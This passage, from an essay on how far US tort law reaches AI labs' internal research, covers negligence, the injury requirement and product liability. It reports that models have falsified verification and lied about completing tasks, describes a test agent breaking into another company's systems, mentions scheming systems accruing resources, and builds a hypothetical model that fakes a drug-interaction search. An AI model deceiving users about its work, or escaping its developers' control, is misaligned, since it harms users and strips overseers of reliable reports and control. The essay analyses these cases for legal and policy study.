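# How far tort liability reaches AI research done inside labs

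## What tort law does and what happens inside an AI lab

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. A tort is the wrong, such as careless driving that breaks someone's leg or a factory leak that ruins a neighbor's well. The injured person (the plaintiff) can bring a case against the person or company responsible (the defendant) without a prosecutor or regulator. If the plaintiff wins, the court can award money, known as damages, or order the defendant to stop.

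Tort law in the United States is mostly state law. Judges have made most of it case by case, though legislatures can change it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that tort law applies by default to a vast range of risky activities, so it covers new technologies even before legislatures act. That includes the work of AI labs, the handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, considers advance regulation of these companies weak and expects tort law to be the main way they are governed until that changes (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

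But a growing part of what labs do with their models happens before anyone outside can use them, and it is much less clear how far tort law applies to that work.

### The parts of a negligence claim

Most lawsuits over accidents are negligence claims. Negligence is liability for an injury caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and the plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and injury. For example, a delivery driver reads a text message at the wheel, runs a red light and hits a cyclist, who breaks her wrist and misses a month of work.

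The driver who ran a red light while texting and broke a woman's wrist owed her a duty of care, because people on the road owe one to everybody else on it. He breached that duty, since a reasonably careful driver watches the lights. The breach caused the injury, because he would have stopped if he had been looking. (If she had broken her wrist in a fall a minute earlier, he would have been just as careless but would not have to pay for it.) Courts also ask whether the injury was a foreseeable result of the carelessness, and a broken bone clearly is. Finally, she suffered harm in the form of the broken wrist and lost wages. The claim would fail if any of these elements were missing. A driver who runs the same light at an empty crossing is just as careless but owes no damages, because he injured nobody.

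An AI developer's duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone suffers bodily harm or property damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty, even without a contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including strangers who have never used its products. But negligence law protects against purely financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. He concludes that the consumer has no claim against the developer under existing negligence doctrine.

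Breach depends on what a careful company would have done, and courts look for outside standards to judge this. If a developer violated a safety statute or ignored precautions that are standard in its industry, that is strong evidence of carelessness. Complying with the applicable regulations helps the defense but does not normally prove that the company was careful enough. Causation may be hard to prove in practice. If a thief uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose system it was.

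Strict liability makes a defendant pay for an injury without proof of carelessness. It covers certain abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Product liability covers injuries from defective products that somebody sold or distributed. Some of its rules are strict, and others are closer to negligence.

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's actual loss, which for the cyclist means her medical bills, lost wages and pain. Punitive damages come on top of that and are meant to punish especially bad conduct or deter others from it.

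### What the prospect of paying does

A damages award moves the cyclist's loss onto the person who carelessly caused it. It also gives other drivers, and the firms that employ them, a reason to be careful. The case for using tort law to govern AI rests mostly on this deterrent effect, since compensation would be little consolation after a catastrophe. Tort law can deter even without a court ruling, because the vast majority of viable claims settle, and what a company agrees to pay depends on what its lawyers think a court would do.

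A simple measure captures how strong the incentive is:

expected liability = chance of harm × chance that a claim succeeds × amount that can be collected

Suppose a laboratory practice has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $200 million of damage to other people's property, and that the victims would win half the time and collect in full. The company's expected liability is 0.001 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $100,000 a year. Liability alone would give the company reason to spend $60,000 a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, but not $150,000, even though the safeguard would prevent $200,000 of expected damage a year. The company's expected liability is only half of the expected damage because half of the lawsuits would fail.

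The last factor is capped because plaintiffs can collect no more than the company's resources allow. A company worth $100 billion that might cause a trillion dollars of damage therefore counts at most a tenth of that damage in its calculations. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons tort law cannot replace regulation, and if forced to choose, they would probably take regulation.

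A company can have a large expected liability before it has injured anyone. It only has to think that it might injure people, and that they could then win and collect damages.

### What labs do before release

A lab first trains a model on an enormous body of text, then sharpens particular skills with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Staff test the model for useful and dangerous abilities. The lab may later release the model, which means making it available to someone outside the company. Staff have often already started using it by then.

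That earlier use is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available for access or use only by the organization that developed it. The definition would cover a small program that sorts the company's mail, but this paper and the others on the subject focus on the most advanced general systems. According to Ramakrishnan, the main purpose of internal deployment at the leading labs is to improve and automate AI research. Labs also have models test and monitor other models. Labs might one day have models trade on the financial markets, and he adds that some lab might already be doing so without any public record of it.

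Automated AI research is AI doing the work of building AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of that work. It reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from the labs, government, universities and civil society. The report divides the work roughly between two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep training runs from crashing, fix bugs and build the simulated environments in which models practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design the experiments and decide which ideas get computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI was mostly helping with the engineering. One lab employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he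 could have made himself.

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a share in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But in a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI.

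AI models have begun to run experiments as well as write code. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model, while keeping the program working. Its model achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and by April 2026 the speedup was about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another trial, Claude agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment,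 but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI also reported reaching its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

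Agent hours measure effort, and much of that effort still needs steering. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later figures from the company, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

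At both companies, AI does most or much of the execution while people choose the goals. At OpenAI, people also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A court asking whether the company took reasonable care can therefore still examine a human decision, but that decision may cover a great deal of work that no person has read line by line. Anthropic already finds that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

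### Why work inside the lab can be dangerous

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, argue that the most capable systems will exist first inside labs, where no customer can reach them. They say these systems may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public versions, and they describe two ways this could go badly.

In one scenario, the lab loses control by unknowingly handing parts of its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The work gives the system access to computing power and other resources, and if the lab has also used it to replace safety researchers, fewer people are left who might notice. In the other scenario, the AI does what its owners want, but research speeds up so much that one company gains power that nobody outside has detected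 or can check, which harms democratic institutions. Stix and colleagues also expect competition to tempt labs to keep their best systems to themselves, possibly for as long as those systems are in use, in which case they would never be released.

The workshop participants had related worries, but for more mundane reasons. As AI takes over more of the research, people understand less of it, because there is more output, less of it is in a form humans can follow, and they have less time to read it. Faster progress also gives everyone, from the lab's own executives to legislators, less time to react to a new capability. Toner and colleagues add that the gap between what exists inside the labs and what the public can see may widen. Research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the labs.

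The participants could not agree on how likely this is. Some expected better AI to do more of the research, which would produce better AI sooner. Others expected the steps that still need people to limit the pace of progress, however fast the rest becomes. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence could settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's data. The participants broadly agreed, though, that the extreme scenarios are possible and worth preparing for.

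Some of the danger has already appeared in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks had exposed new kinds of failure, which the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. The same month, agents from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan calls this the first known case of a misaligned, internally deployed model escaping a frontier lab and causing trouble outside. Neither episode was close to a catastrophe, but both arose during a lab's own testing or internal use, when one would hope to find problems safely.

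### The claim and the main reply

A skeptic could therefore argue that liability responds to injuries, and that internal research mostly causes none until release. A lab can train a model carelessly, test it too little and then use it to develop its successor. This may considerably raise the odds of a disaster, but no one has yet been injured. If that is right, tort law, which governs AI development by default in the United States, has little to act on at the stage where some of the gravest risks arise.

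The main reply is that negligence law already covers any foreseeable physical injury, however it comes about. None of the four elements requires a sale, a customer or a release. Ramakrishnan holds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and that it applies to every activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others. He expressly lists risky internal deployments and failures to guard a model against theft among the routes to harm that he thinks negligence can cover and more specialized rules could not easily cover.

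Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate such a claim with a hypothetical case. Researchers assessing a new model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment, escapes the test environment and eventually spreads to millions of machines, causing significant property damage. Although the company has released nothing, it owed a duty to the owners of those machines. Its containment may have fallen short of reasonable care, the worm caused the damage, and courts compensate that kind of damage. They find it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law.

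The reply seems correct as a statement of the law, and it refutes the cruder claim that liability begins at release. A narrower version still holds, because the lawsuit in the hypothetical depends on the worm getting out. If containment had held, the researchers would have been just as careless and no one could have sued. Many of the harms that worry Stix and the workshop participants would also look nothing like an escaping worm. They would begin with a flaw that one model passes on to the next, and surface years later in a system that AI had largely built. A plaintiff would then have to trace her injury back through several generations of models to a particular careless decision, and find a defendant who could still pay. Whether a lab takes more care today depends on how much weight it gives to a lawsuit that may be years away.

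## Why a risk that has hurt nobody gives no one a claim

A negligence claim needs an injury, so the size of a risk makes no difference until someone is hurt. A federal appeals court stated the rule in 2002 as "No injury, no tort." If no disaster happens, a lab that carelessly created a one-in-ten chance of one owes no more damages than a lab that created a one-in-a-million chance. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2022) trace the injury requirement to English law reports of the early nineteenth century and find it today in most American states and in the French and German civil codes.

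The rule holds even when the danger is serious and the defendant was clearly careless. Michael Buckley, a railroad pipe fitter, worked around asbestos for three years because his employer was negligent. He had no symptoms when he sued for his fear of cancer and the cost of regular medical checks, and the US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997. If he had developed cancer, he could have recovered damages. In 2008 the Oregon Supreme Court rejected a smoker's suit against Philip Morris over her increased risk of lung cancer, because a threat of future physical harm does not support a negligence claim.

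### Risk of future harm in federal court

Federal courts also require a plaintiff to have "standing", a personal stake in the case that includes a concrete injury, because the Constitution lets them decide only real disputes. The Supreme Court applied this requirement to risk in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and flagged the matches. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car salesman refused to sell to him because of the flag. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, under a statute that requires reasonable procedures to keep credit reports accurate. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question. The flags on the other 6,332 had stayed in its internal files.

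The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could claim damages for the careless procedures. Justice Kavanaugh compared a false internal file to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. When the other 6,332 argued that TransUnion might have sent out their files at any moment, he compared them to a woman driving home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if the driver crashes into her, but not if she gets home safely.

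A flawed model that only a lab's staff can use is legally much like the file in TransUnion's database, though the comparison is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a credit file, might get out on its own. The decision also limits what Congress can do. Congress had given consumers a right to sue TransUnion for $100 to $1,000 each, but the Court held that a statutory right cannot replace a concrete injury. A federal law that let any citizen claim damages for careless AI research would probably meet the same objection.

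State courts hear most tort cases, and the federal rule does not bind them, although *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique of the decision, warns that federal standing rules tend to influence judges elsewhere. Even a plaintiff who avoids the standing problem by suing in state court needs an injury to win a negligence case.

The Court left more room for plaintiffs who seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. They may have standing if the risk they face is imminent and substantial. They also need a legal ground for the order, and Adar and Perry say that negligence law gave Buckley none, even while the exposure continued. Other parts of tort law are less strict. The ALI Adviser (2026) reports the approval of a new summary of the law on tort remedies, which covers injunctions against torts that are only threatened. Anyone who tried to stop a training run this way would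 have to prove that the danger was imminent, and the lab would hold nearly all the evidence.

### Exceptions for fear, check-ups and lost chances

Some uninjured people recover damages, usually because a court finds that the risk has already caused another loss, such as fear. Many states let people recover for emotional distress when the defendant put them in physical danger, though often only if the distress is serious or produces physical symptoms. Someone who worries after reading about a lab's experiments would rarely qualify.

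Another is the cost of medical monitoring, the regular check-ups a person needs after exposure to something toxic. The California Supreme Court allowed such claims in some circumstances in 1993, but Oregon's refused one in the Philip Morris case. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its draft rule would have let people with no present injury recover monitoring costs if a defendant had significantly increased their risk of a serious disease. The National Law Review's *American Law Institute Vote on Medical Monitoring Could Spur Increased "No-Injury" Claims* (2023) called that a minority view, and Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, objected that it broke with tradition. The institute's members failed to ratify the rule in May 2023, as Fusco,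 Celender and Pence (2023) reported in *ALI's Medical-Monitoring Proposal May Encourage Claims*. Two years later they approved the volume covering medical monitoring (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2025), but each state's courts still decide whether to follow it.

The nearest equivalent in AI might be a company that pays investigators to search its network because a lab's agents may have got in. Even if the search finds nothing, the company has spent the money. If it sued to get that money back, it would be asking the court for a new kind of recovery. Some courts also make defendants pay to repair dangerous products and buildings before they hurt anyone, but apart from repairs and check-ups, Adar and Perry know of no kind of case in which people regularly recover the cost of guarding against a risk that never materialized.

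Courts also compensate some patients for a lost chance of recovery. Suppose a doctor carelessly misses a cancer, and the patient's chance of survival falls from 40% to 15%. If she dies, her family cannot show that the doctor probably caused her death, because she would probably have died anyway. A court that accepts this doctrine awards 25% of full damages for the 25-point drop in her chance of survival, or $250,000 if full damages would be $1 million. This comes close to charging for risk, but courts allow it only in a narrow set of cases.

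### Whether risk is itself a harm

Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposing someone to a risk harms that person, just as a physical injury does. On that view, damages would equal the added probability of injury multiplied by its cost. If a lab carelessly exposed 300 million people to a 1-in-100,000 chance each of a $1 million injury, each person could claim $10, for a total of $3 billion. About 3,000 people would be injured, and under the existing rule their claims would also total $3 billion. The lab would therefore expect to pay the same amount under either rule, but under Finkelstein's it would pay before anyone got hurt, and even if luck prevented every injury. But the 3,000 would have received $10 each for a $1 million loss, unless they could sue again and make the lab pay twice.

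Courts have not adopted this theory, and many scholars reject it. Scheuerman (2012), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that a risk alone does not set back anyone's interests, and that neither fairness nor efficiency justifies compensation for it. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, similarly argues that if tort liability requires harm, imposing a statistical risk should not be a tort. Statistical risk here means how often a harm occurs among people in a given group.

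Tort law has no equivalent to criminal liability for attempts. In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) explain the injury requirement by arguing that people owe one another a duty to take care not to cause injuries, not a duty to avoid creating risks. In their view, tort law lets an injured person hold the wrongdoer to account, and nobody has grounds to do so before an injury occurs. They treat medical monitoring, rather than as damages, as a court order that makes the defendant fund care before a tort is complete. They concede that if the purpose of tort law is deterrence, it is hard to explain why incomplete torts bring no liability.

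Adar and Perry think the injury requirement is incoherent. In their view, the duty of care is a duty to keep the risk to other people reasonable. People breach it as soon as they are careless, so the wrong is already complete, yet the victim has no remedy until an injury occurs. Adar and Perry would drop the requirement altogether, rather than count risk as an injury, and let people at risk seek injunctions, punitive damages or payments based on the size of the risk.

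Adar and Perry seem to have the stronger argument if the aim is to prevent disasters. A lab decides how careful to be before anyone knows how a risk will turn out, and it makes little sense for its legal position to depend on luck. But they are proposing to change the law, and the change would be hard to apply to AI research. Epidemiologists can use the records of earlier asbestos workers to estimate how many later ones will get cancer. Nobody has comparable records for a new training method, so a court would have little basis for deciding whether its risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000.

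### What the people nearest the lab could claim

Employees may be the first people an accident hurts, for instance if a model that controls laboratory equipment mixes the wrong chemicals, but they usually cannot sue their employer for negligence. Under state workers' compensation statutes, an injured employee receives medical care and part of her lost wages without proving that anyone was careless. In exchange, she gives up her negligence claim against the employer and any payment for pain. The exceptions are narrow and vary by state, typically covering injuries that the employer inflicted on purpose. Buckley could sue his employer because a federal statute gives railroad workers that right in place of workers' compensation. An engineer who merely believes that the lab's experiments are dangerous has no claim for the danger, though she may have one if the company fires her for reporting it.

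Shareholders are in a better position in one respect, because they can sue over financial losses without a physical injury. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court recognized that directors can be liable for failing to oversee their company. Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. Such suits are hard to win, and two of the best-known successes followed deaths. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no process for hearing about food safety. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a similar suit for $237.5 million after two crashes of the 737 MAX.

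The board of an AI lab that never asked what its agents were doing could face the same accusation after an accident. Before an accident, the claim would usually fail because the company, which would receive any damages, would have lost nothing. Courts are also much more willing to fault directors for ignoring violations of the law than for taking business risks. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the interests of both the public and shareholders. But the public cannot enforce that duty, because Delaware law lets only shareholders bring such suits, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the stock.

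Investors can sue for securities fraud even if no accident has happened. They must have bought or sold shares in reliance on a misleading statement that the company made knowingly or recklessly, and lost money when the truth came out. Suppose a lab tells investors that its staff review every change that agents make to its training code, while its managers know that nobody does. If the share price falls when a newspaper reveals this, investors may have a claim even though the code has hurt no one. They would be suing over the statement, so a lab that took the same risks but said nothing about its reviews would usually not owe them anything.

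A lab whose automated research pulls ahead may take customers, staff or investors from a competitor, but outcompeting a rival is not a tort. English judges ruled this way in 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a newcomer whose rival school had forced them to cut their fees. A competitor can sue if a lab's agents damage its computers or steal its secrets, and unfair competition law provides a few other grounds, discussed below with the Hugging Face lawsuits.

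The general public bears most of the risk but has the weakest claim. An ordinary person cannot point to a lost investment or a damaged computer, and she faces the same danger as everyone else. A government can sometimes sue on the public's behalf over a public nuisance, and that possibility is also relevant to the Hugging Face cases.

### A training change from March to the injury

Suppose that in March 2027 a lab's AI agents change how a training process grades a model's work. The old method checked whether the model had carried out each step of a task. The new one, which is faster and cheaper, grades only the model's final report. A researcher approves the change after reading the agents' one-page summary. In June the lab uses the new method to train a successor, which learns to report checks that it never made. The lab's tests miss this, and the lab releases the model in November. In May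 2028 a user asks whether two of her medicines are safe to take together. The model replies that it has searched a database of drug interactions and found no problem. It never ran the search, and she ends up in the hospital with internal bleeding.

The behavior is plausible. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which AI companies said they had seen models falsify verification and lie to users about completing tasks.

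Nobody can sue in March. The researcher may already have been careless, but the woman has lost nothing and may never have heard of the lab. In June the flaw exists in a working model, but the model is still inside the lab and nobody has a claim because it has harmed no one. If the model injured an employee at this stage, workers' compensation would cover the injury, and if it damaged a stranger's property, the stranger could sue for negligence.

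The November release exposes millions of people to the flaw, and product liability may apply. But an unharmed user is in much the same position as Buckley. Some customers might argue that they overpaid for a defective product. Scheuerman found courts "intractably divided" over such lawsuits, and Adar and Perry report that claims for the reduced value of a product that has not itself failed have mostly lost. A user who discovered the flaw could also ask for an injunction.

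The woman's own claim begins in May 2028. The injury requirement helps her here, because the time limit for a negligence suit does not start until she has suffered a loss, even though the lab changed its training method 14 months earlier.

She then has to show that a careless decision by the lab caused her injury. The release is the easiest target, since she can say that the lab should have tested more. But if its tests were as good as anyone could reasonably expect, the approval in March may be the only careless decision left. To win on that basis she needs four things to be true:

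- A careful reviewer would have noticed the problem with the new grading method.
- The lab would then have kept the old method.
- A model trained with the old method would not have invented the database search.
- She would not have taken the two medicines together if the model had answered honestly.

Civil plaintiffs must show that their account is more likely than not. If each of the four statements is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but every extra step gives the defense another point to dispute. There would be more steps if the June model had helped to design the next model and that later model had misled her.

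Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, because courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In one 1962 case, a sailor went overboard, and by the time the captain learned he was missing, over five hours had passed since the last sighting. The captain decided against a search. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court made the defendant pay in full. In *Zuchowicz* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. This reasoning would suit the woman's case well, because the danger of grading only final reports is that a model will learn to write false ones.

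But this leniency depends on strong evidence of carelessness, which is in the lab's records. Ramakrishnan himself warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from creating such records, because investigating a risk produces evidence that the company knew about it, which can expose it to punitive damages. Regulators often require makers of other dangerous products to test them anyway, but he finds no comparable pressure on AI developers. If the lab never compared the two grading methods, the woman's lawyers may not discover that March mattered.

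They would probably concentrate on the release. This matters little to her, since the same company pays either way, but it matters more to the lab. Its lawyers will expect courts to examine its tests in November more closely than its agents' work in March, so the lab has a stronger reason to test models before release than to supervise the research that produces them. A lab that never released the June model would not have even that reason to test it.

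### Harms that never become anyone's claim

Some harms from AI research would leave nobody with a claim even after they had happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI governance, lists several in *The limits of liability* (2024). If people use AI to spread misinformation or interfere with an election, the damage is real, but any particular voter is unlikely to have grounds to sue. Labs will also tend to do too little safety research, because a lab that pays for a discovery shares the benefit with other labs that use it, and no one can sue a company for research it did not do.

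Weil also concedes that liability cannot deal with much of the pressure that labs put on one another. In his example, a developer near the frontier publishes details of its model and training process. Labs that were behind catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. He thinks holding the first developer responsible for what follows would be neither appropriate nor feasible. Automated research could have the same effect without any published technical details, if a rival learned that a lab's agents had doubled its pace.

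Suppose news of this kind leads a rival to cut its testing short, which raises the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 1.5%. The first lab's progress has added $50 million of expected damage, but none of it is included in that lab's expected liability. If the accident happens, the victims will sue the rival, because the rival chose to hurry. The rival may keep testing to avoid that lawsuit, but only to the extent that it expects to lose and to be able to pay.

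## Why product liability starts only at sale or distribution

Once the lab in the medicine example had released its model, the woman who was hospitalized could try a product liability claim, which might not require her to prove that anyone at the lab was careless. The standard American statement of the rule is section 1 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability. Under that section, a business that "sells or distributes a defective product" is liable if the defect injures someone or damages property.

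The rule exists partly because injured people rarely know what went wrong inside a factory. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made this point in a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle that broke in a waitress's hand. The rule can help plaintiffs a great deal. Under California's standard jury instruction on design defects, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

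The woman with the two medicines would challenge the design of the November model, which reports checks it never made. She would still have to prove that the false report contributed to her bleeding, but not what a careful reviewer would have noticed in March. Ramakrishnan cautions that the test for a defective design is often close to negligence. Even so, she benefits a good deal if the burden of proof falls on the company, which holds the records. A lab that expects such claims has a reason to find flaws before release, including those its own agents introduced.

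All this assumes that an AI model is a product, which courts have disputed for some time. For internal research, the bigger obstacle to product liability is that nobody has sold or distributed anything.

### Whether software is a product

The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. Software might qualify on that basis, but courts have been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to do so for video games, films and internet material that had allegedly led a customer to kill. In 2022 a Florida trial court decided that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. The plaintiff had been hit by a Lyft driver and blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any ideas it contained.

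In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first major ruling on a modern chatbot. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. He died by suicide the following February, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service.

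Judge Anne Conway allowed the product claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore claim, for example, that the app did not check users' ages or that its makers had programmed the characters with human mannerisms. The judge had to assume at this stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective.

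No appeals court reviewed the decision. The defendants asked to appeal early and the court refused, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and by January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app was a product, but Ramakrishnan finds no state whose courts have clearly settled whether software in general is one.

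The next rulings may come from California. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a court there coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026. The cases are now titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Google is fighting a similar suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot. It argues that the complaint is framed as a challenge to the chatbot's design but is about what the chatbot wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026).

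The lab in the medicine example would make the same argument, since a false sentence misled the woman. She would reply that the lab chose a grading method that taught the model to write such sentences. Her argument seems better because it would apply to any subject on which the model made up a search. But if a court took Google's view, she would be left with a negligence claim and would have to prove its four elements.

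All of these disputes concern software that the public could use. Even if every American court followed Judge Conway, the rule would not cover a model that had never left the lab.

### Models that nobody has sold

Ramakrishnan describes several ways a lab's carelessness could injure people without a sale. In one, the lab guards a model's weights poorly, and an employee steals them and uses the model to kill many people. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. In another, the lab sends the weights to a government agency for classified safety tests, and a foreign adversary intercepts them on the way. Labs already make such deliveries for other purposes; OpenAI staff, with armed guards, carried the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

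Ramakrishnan also imagines a lab that considers its new model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a trusted outside tester. One of the tester's employees turns out to be a criminal, which the lab would have discovered if it had vetted the tester properly. He concludes that product liability covers none of this because there has been no commercial sale or distribution.

He is probably right about theft and interception. He is less clearly right about private access, because under section 20 of the Restatement a business can distribute a product without charging for it, for instance by handing it out to promote its use. A lab that submits a model for safety tests is not promoting anything. But if it lets a large customer try the model for a month in the hope of a contract, that looks much more like distribution, even though the public still cannot use the model.

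Motive also matters for open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Companies sometimes give one product away to sell more of another that works with it. Ramakrishnan thinks a release with that aim is arguably a commercial distribution, while one without any commercial motive almost certainly is not. On this reading, if an open-weight model persuaded a teenager to hurt himself, a cloud company that released it to sell more computing could face product liability, but a charity that released the same model without a commercial motive almost certainly would not.

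Ramakrishnan's example of internal deployment is a model that a lab never releases but uses as a sales agent, which tries to sell strangers on message boards subscriptions to the lab's other chatbots. The model tells a stranger that his psychotic delusions about his brother are true, and he attacks the brother. According to Ramakrishnan, the brother's product liability claim fails because the lab did not sell or distribute the sales agent. The claim would not fail just because the brother never dealt with the lab, since courts also let injured bystanders sue, as Florida's Supreme Court did in 1976.

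A good plaintiff's lawyer might contest even that, because the strangers exchange messages with the model much as they would with a free chatbot, and the lab has put it there to make money. The lawyer would have no comparable argument about a model that does research, since it writes training code for the company that built it and no outsider uses it. Legally, it resembles a machine tool that a car factory has built for its own use. Drivers can bring product claims over the cars, but a passer-by injured by the machine needs some other kind of claim. Ramakrishnan would use negligence in all of these cases.

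### Whether courts should stretch the rule

Courts have extended product liability before, as when the California Supreme Court applied it in 1970 to businesses that lease out goods rather than sell them. Ramakrishnan argues that extensions like this one involved companies that supplied a product to others for commercial reasons. Applying the rule to a model that never leaves the lab would be a much bigger change.

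He also worries about side effects, because once something is a product, everyone in its chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights with no commercial motive, and the model gives dangerous information to users who have shown clear signs of being suicidal. A hobbyist builds the model into a small app and puts it online. If courts ignore the developer's lack of commercial motive, they will find it hard to excuse the hobbyist on that ground, and he becomes liable for a defect he did not create.

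Courts could make an exception for the hobbyist, who can neither press the manufacturer to make the product safer nor spread the cost of injuries. A California appeals court looked at both abilities when it considered Amazon's liability in 2021. But Ramakrishnan expects the law to become harder to predict as judges have to make more exceptions.

The hobbyist who redistributes a model is a good reason to be careful with open-weight releases, but he has little bearing on models that never leave the lab, because they have no later distributors. Product liability is hard to apply to internal deployment because much of it assumes a customer. One common test is whether a product was as safe as consumers expect, and an internal research agent has no consumers. A court could instead consider what a lab's neighbors expect of it, but that would be close to deciding whether the lab took reasonable care,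 which is already the question in a negligence case.

Product liability also directs jurors to the finished product, while the danger in automated research comes mostly from how people and agents do the work. Under California's instruction, jurors consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible. Ramakrishnan points out that developers do not design a model's weights in the ordinary sense, since an automated process of trial and error finds them. If the complaint is that the lab tested too little, asking about alternative designs is a confusing way to raise it. Catherine Sharkey, perhaps the best-known defender of product liability for AI, answers that plaintiffs can cite a developer's choices about training data and testing as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks the emphasis on the product will sometimes distort how jurors weigh those choices. A jury might then spend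 little time on whether anyone had read the code that a lab's agents wrote.

### First use under the new EU directive

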